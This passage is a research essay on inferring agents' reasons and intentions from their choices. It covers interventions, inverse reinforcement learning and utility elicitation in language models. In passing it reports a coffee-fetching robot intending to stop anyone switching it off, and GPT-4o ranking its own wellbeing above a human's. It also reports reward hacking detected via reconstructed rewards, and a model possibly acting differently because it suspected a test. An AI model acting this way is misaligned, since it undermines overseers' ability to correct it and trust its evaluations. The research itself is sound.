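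They suggest choosing between such explanations by their simplicity and by evidence other than choices, including what people say. They think people may know what they care about better than they know what made them care about it. If so, Coco could be reliable about his interest in size but unreliable about the influence of chocolate.

### The colour of the cups

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, doubts that Dietrich and List's model explains what a reason is. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over peppermint tea because she prefers the taste, and the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which she cares only about the colour of the cup predicts her choices just as well. Dietrich and List could rule out the cup-colour model by defining the salient properties as the ones that are her reasons, but then they couldn't use salience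 to explain what reasons are.

A reward model has the same difficulty when correct answers are always longer. Dietrich and List offer a partial solution for cases with enough variety. They count a property as *revealed* salient if adding it to an option, or removing it, makes a difference to what the person chooses in otherwise similar contexts. In this case, someone could change the cups:

| What she cares about | Coffee in red, tea in blue | Coffee in blue, tea in red | Both in red | Coffee in red or in blue |
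|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the drink | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Either |
| Only the colour | Coffee | Tea | Either | Red |
| Both, the drink more | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Red |
| Both, the colour more | Coffee | Tea | Coffee | Red |

The first column is the same in every row, but the other three together distinguish all four explanations. Those columns don't show what she likes about coffee, because its taste, smell and caffeine all move to the new cup together.

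She also has to know about the change. Suppose the cups have lids, and she has learned that red means coffee. If someone secretly swaps the drinks, she will still pick the red cup because she takes its colour as a sign of coffee. She will get tea, and an observer who assumes she knew about the swap will wrongly conclude that she likes red.

Schwarz makes a related distinction between what ultimately matters to an agent and facts that bear on how to achieve it. In Schwarz's example, someone carries an umbrella because it is raining. She could walk through the rain warm and dry, or cold and wet. It rains in both outcomes, so the rain can't make the first one better. Being warm and dry ultimately matters to her, and the rain bears on how to achieve this. In ordinary conversation both are reasons for carrying an umbrella, but Schwarz argues that Dietrich and List's model covers only the first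 kind.

If a woman puts up an umbrella in the rain, an IRL researcher would put warmth and dryness in the reward function and the rain in the model of how actions lead to outcomes. The two are fairly easy to separate by watching her walk through a covered arcade on a rainy day. She will stay dry there without the umbrella, so she has no reason to keep it up, but a reward function that gave her points for using an umbrella whenever it rained would predict that she did. If "it's raining" is her motivating reason, though, even a perfect reward function won't contain it, and an observer has to combine the reward function with what she believes about the weather.

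### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention behind an action as what the agent was trying to bring about. On this definition, the agent intended an outcome of its action if a different action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action also led to the outcome.

In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose burning the garage costs him 2, the insurance pays 10, and it makes no difference to him whether the car is destroyed.

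| | Burn the garage | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 |
| If he gets the payout anyway | 8 | 10 |
| If the car is destroyed anyway | 8 | 0 |

If Bob got the payout whether or not he burned the garage, leaving the garage alone would be better than burning it, so he intended to get the payout. If the car were destroyed either way, burning the garage would still be better by 8, so the damage to the car was a side effect.

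In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $U$ the agent's utility. The agent intended the outcomes $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative when the outcomes in $Y$ are fixed at whatever π would have made them.

The full definition can hold an outcome fixed in some circumstances and not in others. Ward and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends videos and is scored on how long people watch. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which raises the score. The user would have fallen asleep whatever the algorithm recommended, so the algorithm didn't intend that viewing time. Ward and colleagues prove that agents can intend only outcomes that they believe their decisions affect.

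Under the definition, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off first. To find out which of these is the end, an observer can supply each one and compare what the robot does. A robot that already has beans will go straight to the machine, while one that already has coffee has no use for the beans or the machine. This test complements the one with the broken coffee machine, which blocked the outcome instead of supplying it.

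### Several reasons at once

Sometimes an agent acts for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7.

If she could keep her money and still get one of the benefits, keeping it would be worth only 4, so she would give. If she could get two of them, keeping it would be worth 8, so she would keep it. Any two benefits are therefore just enough to make keeping the money as good as giving it. Each of the three belongs to such a pair, so she intended all of them. The donation also signs her up for a newsletter she doesn't care about. Adding the newsletter to a set of outcomes never changes her choice, so she didn't intend it.

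The definition can miss minor reasons. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and destroying her car is worth 1 to him, so burning the garage is now worth 9. If he got the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he would leave it alone, and the damage to the car still counts as a side effect. If destroying the car were worth 3, burning the garage would be worth 11, so he would burn it even with the payout guaranteed, and he would have intended both the payout and the damage. But even in the first case, Bob may well have thought of the damage as a point in favour of the fire.

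In *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, Crumpler and Grossman (2008) let participants give some of their money to a charity of their choice. The experimenter also contributed, but gave one dollar less for every dollar a participant gave, so the charity received a fixed amount whatever the participant did. About 57% of participants still gave something, and the average gift was 20% of the money they had.

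If these donors understood the arrangement, they can't have given only to increase the charity's income. Economists often attribute such gifts to *warm glow*, the satisfaction of giving. But the donors may also have felt a duty to contribute, or wanted to look generous to the experimenter. These figures also don't show how many people care about the charity's income. To find that out, we would need to know what the same people would have given if their gifts had changed it.

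### Inferring intentions from behaviour

To apply the definition directly, an observer has to know the agent's utility function and beliefs, which are usually what the observer is trying to find out. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses only behaviour. Let Γ(*M*) be the policy that an agent adopts in environment *M*. The observer changes the environment so that the outcomes *Y* will happen anyway, and checks whether the agent adopts a different policy:

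$$\Gamma(M) \ne \Gamma(M_{Y}).$$

If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes has the same effect, the agent behaviourally intended *Y*.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility after every possible change to the environment. It must also choose the original policy over the alternative only when the original is strictly better, so it changes its behaviour if the two are tied.

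This is another assumption about the planner, and real agents can violate it in either direction. Suppose Bob has spent weeks planning the fire. He then learns that the money is coming anyway, but burns the garage out of inertia. His behaviour doesn't change, so the test wrongly implies that he never intended to get the payout. An agent may also change its behaviour for a reason unrelated to the outcome. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural version could attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

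*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a graded measure, the "intention quotient", for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It is close to 1 when there is strong evidence that the agent acted intentionally. If a recorded run doesn't provide enough evidence, the method generates runs in altered circumstances.

### A coin, a banana and an explosive

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to AI agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it in front of an agent trained on normal levels, the agent still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so by this test it had been going there for the coin.

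The coin and the end of the level had always appeared together, like the coffee and the red cup, and moving the coin separated them. Ward and colleagues note that it isn't feasible to check every combination of outcomes, so the coin might still have been one of several joint reasons for the first agent. Moving the coin also doesn't show whether the second agent was looking for coins or for anything that looks like a coin.

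They also tested GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. In one test, they told it to get the user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana", but continued when the user said "apple". In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it hinted at monkeys first. These checks are useful because the goal was known in advance, and the test identified it correctly.

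The test is less reliable when nobody knows the goal. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin. It told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help. That is plausible, but the news about the ambulance may also have made aspirin seem safer to recommend.

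In the last test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Alternatively, Ward and colleagues suggest, GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have recognised this all along but given more weight to avoiding harm because the user mentioned C-4.

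The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. A better test would include a third prompt that names C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refuses that prompt too, naming the explosive is enough to explain the refusal.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this kind of checking on a large scale. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in language models' responses to real users. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

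In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function named randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

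This is much stronger evidence than a single pair of responses, because language models can change their answers after trivial changes in wording. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. They filter such unstable cases out of their evaluation data, along with edits that change several things at once.

The experiments show that the names caused the mistake, but a cause need not be a reason, as with the position of the stockings. If Gemma had a reason for its answer at all, it was presumably that the function seemed to return numbers within a range. Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations are testable claims about behaviour, not descriptions of the model's internal computation.

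### What the agent has to believe

An intervention can reveal an agent's reasons only if the observer knows how it changes the agent's view of the situation. If the insurance company has decided to pay Bob but hasn't told him, he will still burn down the garage even if he is doing it for the money. The observer needs to know that Bob believes he will be paid whether or not he burns it down.

The observer also needs to know how the agent thinks of the outcome. Ward and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. If his uncle had been certain to die anyway, Louis would have stayed at home. Louis thought of the pedestrian and his uncle as two people and didn't intend to run over either of them, but an observer who knows they were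 the same person might conclude that he ran his uncle over intentionally.

It isn't enough for the agent to have accurate beliefs about everything it has seen. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to make as many patients as possible healthy. It knows exactly how well each treatment works for its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take a second drug, which improves their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that the AI might have, which give these chances of a good result:

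| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, either model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the second drug, first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the second drug, second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The two models make the same predictions about everything the AI has observed, but differ on what happens when a drug changes a patient's blood pressure, because they are based on different assumptions about why patients with good blood pressure do well. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has watched all of its decisions still can't predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

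If the AI switches to treatment 0 for the new patients, an observer who doesn't know its goal could easily conclude that it cares about something other than health, when in fact it cares about health and has the second model. Bellot and colleagues show that observing an agent in more environments narrows the range of models it could have, provided its beliefs are accurate in those environments too. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

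Telling one reason from another is even harder with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can reasonably assume animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing, and infer their beliefs from there, whereas a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. A model that only holds conversations also takes few actions that observers can compare with its words.

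Some agents may lack the relevant beliefs. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a legal definition under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A *model-free* agent learns which actions tend to earn reward without learning a model of their effects. It may behave as if it had such a belief, but it is doubtful that it has one.

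### Which reasons an intervention can separate

Interventions work best when the observer can change each consideration separately and the agent can see the change. They can separate the drink from the colour of the cup, the payout from the damage to the car, and the coin from the end of the level as possible reasons. They can usually also distinguish an end from a means to it, because the observer can supply the end without the means. How much a successful test proves depends on which alternatives the observer thought of, so moving the coin is informative only to someone who has noticed that it was always at the end of the level.

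Other considerations can't be separated in practice. Someone who helps a friend may do it for the friend's sake or for the pleasure of knowing she has helped. To separate these reasons, an experimenter would have to give her the pleasure without the knowledge, or make her believe she had helped when she hadn't. She would have to discover the deception before it could test whether she minds being deceived, and by then she would be choosing in a different situation.

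It may also be impossible to remove one consideration without changing others. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a language model that may have behaved in a certain way because it suspected that it was being tested, though it never said so. Editing the prompt to remove the suspicion could also remove other influences on its behaviour. Tools that read a model's internal activity might help, but the three that Karvonen and colleagues tried didn't help an AI predictor tell which edits would change a model's behaviour. This is discouraging, although the experiments tested only cases where a clear edit was available.

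A different problem is that an agent can recognise a reason without acting on it, as in the example of early-morning hoovering. Suppose two women have the same utilities and beliefs, and either saving time or annoying the neighbour would be enough to make each of them hoover early. Today one acts on both considerations, and the other acts only to save time. They could behave identically after every change an observer might make, and Ward and colleagues' definition gives them the same intentions. Any evidence of the difference would have to concern how each woman made her decision today, and could include what she says about it.

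## Reading an AI system's preferences from its choices

In *utility elicitation*, researchers ask a language model to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and fit a utility function to its answers, much as economists do with a shopper's purchases. The fitted function often predicts the model's further answers very well. It is less clear whether the fitted utilities influence what the model does when nobody asks what it prefers.

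### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, questioned 23 language models about 500 possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each prompt, they described two events and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question in both orders and pooled the results.

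They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. For outcomes $x$ and $y$, let $d$ be the mean utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, and let $v$ be the sum of their two variances. The language model should then choose $x$ with probability

$$\Phi\big(d/\sqrt{v}\,\big),$$

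where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the mean utility of $x$ is 1 higher than that of $y$ and both variances are 1, $x$ should win 76% of the time. If both variances are 0.1, it should win 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula from reward modelling works in a similar way, but it doesn't allow some outcomes to have more variable utilities than others.

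Larger models gave more consistent answers. A set of three outcomes forms a cycle if a model picks the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

The utilities also passed more demanding tests. In large models, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. Situations that tend to lead to good outcomes had higher utilities than situations that don't, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. The models' answers therefore seem to take account of how likely a situation is to lead to a given outcome.

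Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's utility for saving different numbers of people from each country, then used the curves to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. By these rates, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

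These results are strong evidence that the answers follow a consistent ranking. But each utility scores a whole outcome, so it doesn't identify which feature of that outcome mattered. Nationality may have influenced GPT-4o directly, or through something the model associates with a country, such as wealth or life expectancy.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. However, naming a painting requires much the same judgement as choosing between two given options, so the result mainly shows that the ranking holds when the question format changes.

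### Reading utilities off the model's scores

A language model gives every possible next word or piece of a word a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this conversion has exactly the same form as a standard economic model of choice. It is the Boltzmann formula, with logits in place of the $Q$ values and $1/\tau$ in place of β, where the *temperature* τ controls how random the output is. If the logits count as utilities, anyone who can run the language model can look up its utilities instead of estimating them.

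The mathematics is correct, but this is the logarithm solution from IRL again. When τ is 1, the logit for "A" is the logarithm of the probability of answering "A", plus a constant. Calling the logit a utility adds nothing unless the logits for many different choices follow a simpler pattern.

Buchanan and Foster therefore looked for a pattern by offering twelve models menus of investments with different expected returns and levels of risk. They estimated each model's aversion to risk as a single number. Suppose, for illustration, that the utility of an investment is its expected return minus $r$ times the square of its standard deviation. One investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor with $r = 1$ chooses the riskier investment (a utility of 0.08 against 0.04), and one with $r = 3$ chooses the safer one (0.02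 against 0).

All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees, and ranked investments consistently. But moving an investment to another place in the menu, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured it. These changes usually left the order of preference the same, so they mattered mainly when two investments were nearly equal in value.

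### Offering the preferred outcome as a prize

If a model really wants an outcome, it might work harder to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting different policies. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

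The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the offer of funding.

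Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A plea to try hard, instead of none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause as the prize, instead of no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

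The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the plea to try hard improved the work in 25. The plea also changed the texts measurably, for example by making essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer.

Zhou and Ackerman tested several simple explanations for why the models didn't produce better work for outcomes they preferred. The models weren't doing their best, because their work for a preferred outcome was no better than their work from the ordinary prompt, and the plea led to clearly better work than that prompt. Larger differences in utility didn't improve the work, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better work than a competition with no prize.

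### Preferring without trying harder

The utilities predicted new choices of the same kind but not the models' effort. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking in forced choices is no evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model in other settings. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that the models have no preferences at all. Effort is also a rather indirect measure of preference.

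A professional translator may care much more about one client's cause than another's and still translate equally well for both, because she does all her work to the same standard. Her preference would show if she had to choose between the two jobs. The models can't have been working to a fixed standard like hers, because the plea to try hard improved their work. But the plea is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions, so a model's effort might depend on what the user asks for, regardless of what the model itself would choose.

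The models may also not have believed the promise. A person who thought the sponsor was fictional wouldn't try harder for a prize, however much she wanted it, and the experiment didn't measure whether the models expected the sponsor to keep its promise. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which shows that the description of the prize can affect quality. However, Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to the subject without expecting any harm to follow.

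A small effect is also possible, since the interval extends to 53.6%, but it would be far smaller than the effect of asking for more effort.

Preferences may have more influence on other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues found models' preferences reflected in the donation advice the models gave and in what they refused to do, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving donation advice resembles the original forced choices much more than writing essays does. A model that decides where to send money could favour one country over another without trying any harder, so the failure to find extra effort gives little reassurance about such a model.

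### Estimating beliefs and costs together

Sam ate wasabi because he thought it was avocado, and an observer who didn't know this would have inferred the wrong preference. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem by asking models for their beliefs as well as their decisions. In their experiments, a model reads about a patient and diagnoses a disease, rules it out or defers the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimates the probability that the patient has the disease.

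Let $p$ be this probability. If $c_{FP}$ is the cost of diagnosing a disease that isn't there, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing one that is, and $c_D$ the cost of deferring, the expected costs of the three decisions are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_D .$$

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed disease costs 4, and deferring costs 0.5:

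| Probability of disease | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Diagnose |

If a model rules out a disease in a patient who has a 30% chance of having it, the model may assign a low penalty to missed diseases, or it may have estimated the chance at 10%. The model's own probability estimate helps distinguish these explanations. Yamin and colleagues estimated the penalties that best accounted for each model's decisions, using a Boltzmann-type formula that makes decisions with lower penalties more likely.

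The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with two levels of reasoning. The estimated costs, combined with the models' stated probabilities, matched 61–82% of their decisions. The costs the models reported themselves matched only 24–60%. The estimated costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. For Llama, the gap was also tiny, 61.3% against 60.4% when it reported its costs for specific patients. Some models deferred nearly every time on some of the medical problems, which any low cost of deferring would explain.

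The most revealing test included a model's own probability estimate in the prompt for the decision. If the model's decisions were already based on that estimate and its preferences were fixed, the decisions should have stayed the same. Instead, the models deferred less often, as if their preference against deferring had grown stronger. Either the original decisions weren't based on the stated probability, or the preferences depend on how the prompt presents the problem, or both.

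Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The estimated costs usually moved in the right direction, though often by too little or too much, and in a quarter of cases for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning they moved the wrong way. The researchers then tried to predict how much each instruction would improve the decisions. Predictions that assumed a model had fully adopted the new costs correlated moderately with the actual improvements (0.56). When the researchers instead gave the models correct probabilities and assumed that the costs stayed the same, the correlation was weakly negative (−0.26). Separating beliefs from costs therefore helped to predict the effect of new costs but not of new beliefs.

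### Stated principles and actual choices

Models might also misreport their principles. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them specific cases. They measured the gap between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed it. For example, a model that endorses a principle 90% of the time but follows it 50% of the time has a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, out of the comparison because it declined to take sides on most of the general questions.

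In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that people choosing a partner put attractiveness before money. When the prompt said "You are Peter", it chose the more attractive of two women. When the prompt said "You are Kate" and described two men with the same looks and incomes as the women, it chose the richer man. Asked to explain the second choice, it cited compatibility and financial stability but not gender, although only the names and sexes had changed.

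The omission is good evidence that something missing from the explanation influenced the choice, as in the study of stockings. It is weaker evidence of a conflict between the model's principles and its preferences. The general question was about what people do, and in the specific ones the model had to play Peter or Kate. GPT-4.1 may have been predicting how men and women choose, so neither answer necessarily expresses the model's own preference.

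Another case concerns how a model attributes reasons. An employee who has contributed 5% less than everyone else insists on equal bonuses. When the employee was a colleague, GPT-4.1 explained this by his wish to maximise his pay, but when the employee was "you", it cited the difficulty of measuring performance. A model asked for its own reasons might give a similarly generous account.

### Recovering the reward a model was tuned on

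Researchers can also apply IRL to language models, and here they can check the result against a reward they know. Developers often tune a model to score highly on a reward model without straying too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best tuned policy $\pi_E$ is related to the original policy $\pi_0$ by

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\lambda\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and a larger λ keeps the tuned model closer to the original. Taking logarithms gives

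$$R(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

Suppose tuning makes a model four times as likely to give a polite answer and half as likely to give a blunt one. The reward for the polite answer must then be higher than the reward for the blunt one by $\lambda \log 8$, or about 2.1λ. The constant $c(x)$ cancels out of the comparison because it is the same for every response to a prompt.

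In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this relationship to reconstruct rewards from responses alone. They trained a network to pick out the tuned model's response from among responses by the original model. The network's scores correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or higher. New models tuned on these scores performed about as well as models tuned on the true reward, winning roughly half of the comparisons between them.

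This is a solid result about what the tuning rewarded. Beigi and colleagues use it to find *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a higher score without giving better answers, for instance by writing more. They also make the stronger claim that the reconstructed reward is the objective the model has internalised. But a model may write long answers because tuning rewarded length, without having length or reward as a goal. Writing long answers would then be more like a habit, and the reconstructed reward would explain how the model acquired it. They acknowledge that other reward functions could produce the same behaviour, and they aim only for one that explains how tuning changed it.

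### What would make a reason the model's own

Suppose a model recommends a malaria charity, and an observer says it did so because the charity saves many lives per dollar. Whether this can be the model's own motivating reason depends partly on what beliefs and desires are. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine two of the main philosophical views of beliefs and desires.

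*Interpretationists*, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by them. How the system works inside is not directly relevant. On this view, saving lives cheaply is the model's reason if the best overall explanation of its behaviour includes that reason. The explanation has to cover much more than the model's answers to forced choices. If a model consistently ranks one country's people above another's but the ranking affects nothing else it does, the best explanation may only be that it answers such questions in a certain way.

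It is too easy to find some account that fits a system's behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, define an interpretation as a goal together with an imagined world that the system is taken to believe it is acting in. The interpretation is acceptable if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of reaching the goal in that world. They prove that every system has an acceptable interpretation. If the system's behaviour isn't random, there is also an interpretation under which every other behaviour would do worse.

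The proof relies on an imagined world in which the system can never succeed once it departs from its actual behaviour. On this interpretation, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 17 degrees believes that it would fail forever if it didn't. Like the greedy planner that rewarded the dieter for whatever she did, the interpretation fits the behaviour perfectly without explaining it. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet show which interpretations are better. An interpretationist needs a way to judge this before crediting the model with a concern for saving lives.

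Their framework also can't represent how an agent thinks of a fact. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, though both describe the same jar. A motivating reason is a consideration as the agent sees it, so we may find a goal and a set of beliefs that fit the agent's behaviour and still not know its reason.

*Representationalists*, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, require an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. On this view, the charity's effectiveness is the model's reason only if a state that represents it helped to produce the recommendation. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do have internal representations. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers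 then used a *probe*, a small classifier trained for the purpose, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%.

Mazeika and colleagues used probes to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity as it processed descriptions of outcomes. In larger models, these predictions matched the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The activity therefore contains information about how the model ranks outcomes, but a probe can't show whether the model uses that information. Researchers could test this by altering the activity and checking whether the model's choices change, and whether anything else does.

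The probe may also have found something that correlates with utility rather than utility itself. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise this worry about probes for truth, which might be detecting what experts widely believe. A utility probe might similarly be detecting how favourably people write about an outcome. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers need to observe behaviour in many contexts as well as examine a model's internals. They discuss an account of desire that includes being disposed to bring something about, taking pleasure in it, thinking it good, and noticing information that bears on it, and forced choices test very little of this.

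Sceptics deny that language models meet either standard. Some say that a model trained to predict the next word only reproduces patterns in text, in which case the charity's effectiveness can't be its motivating reason. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a good way to predict text about it. Others suspect that models merely memorise, but memorisation can't explain why the Othello model played equally well from an opening that the researchers had left out of its training.

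These replies work well against the claim that models represent nothing, but less well as evidence that models have desires, which Goldstein and Levinstein leave as an open question. They think instability may be the most serious problem. If slightly different wording changes what a model seems to be aiming at, its behaviour is hard to explain by a single goal.

They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. Neither answer helps utility elicitation much. If each conversation is a separate agent, utilities fitted to thousands of conversations describe a population, as a reward model trained on many raters does. If the model always wants to please the user, its choice to save lives in Japan reflects what it thinks the user would like, and the fitted utilities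 misrepresent what it wants.

AI agents that carry out long tasks provide better evidence of desires. A coding agent may divide a job into steps, write a program, test it and change its plan when a test fails. Beliefs and desires explain this behaviour naturally. Goldstein and Levinstein object that the agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and that current agents start each session without memories. The first objection seems weak as a point about reasons. An employee may fix a fault only because her manager asked her to, and the manager's request is still her reason.

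### How models differ from people

Consistency tests work in much the same way for people and models, and in both cases they can't show whose preferences the choices reflect. An economist who sees only a woman's purchases can't tell whether she is shopping for herself or her neighbour. A researcher who sees only a model's choices can't tell whether it is choosing for itself, for a character it is playing or for the user it expects.

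An observer also needs to know what the agent believes. It is easy to ask a model, but its answer is more behaviour that needs interpreting. Yamin and colleagues tested how errors in the stated probabilities would affect their results. Random errors averaging about 10% changed their main cost estimates by no more than 2.5%. This is reassuring about random errors, but the estimates could still be wrong if a model's stated probabilities consistently differ from the ones it acts on.

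A model's answer to a forced choice usually has no consequences, whereas a shopper who chooses apples pays for them and takes them home. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences. Although its questions ask for choices, the method is in this respect closer to an opinion survey than to a record of purchases.

People and animals also have needs that make some explanations of their behaviour more plausible than others. Someone who hasn't eaten all day and walks into a bakery is probably hungry. When GPT-4o ranks its own wellbeing above an American's, no comparable need supports the explanation that it wants to be well. It may be repeating what characters in its training data would say.

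Language models' preferences may also be easier to change than people's. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, compared people and language models using a model of polite speech. If a friend bakes a cake that deserves one star out of five, a speaker has to balance giving useful information, making the friend feel good, and appearing honest or kind. People trying to be both informative and kind tend to choose indirect remarks, such as that the cake was "not amazing". Instructions to be informative or to be kind shifted this balance more in language models than in people.

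Small changes in wording can alter human annotators' choices too. But a person told to be kind is also influenced by their existing habits and relationships, whereas a model's prompt may supply most of its goal. Training can also change a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have whatever attitude to risk they chose, and its choices closely matched the target.

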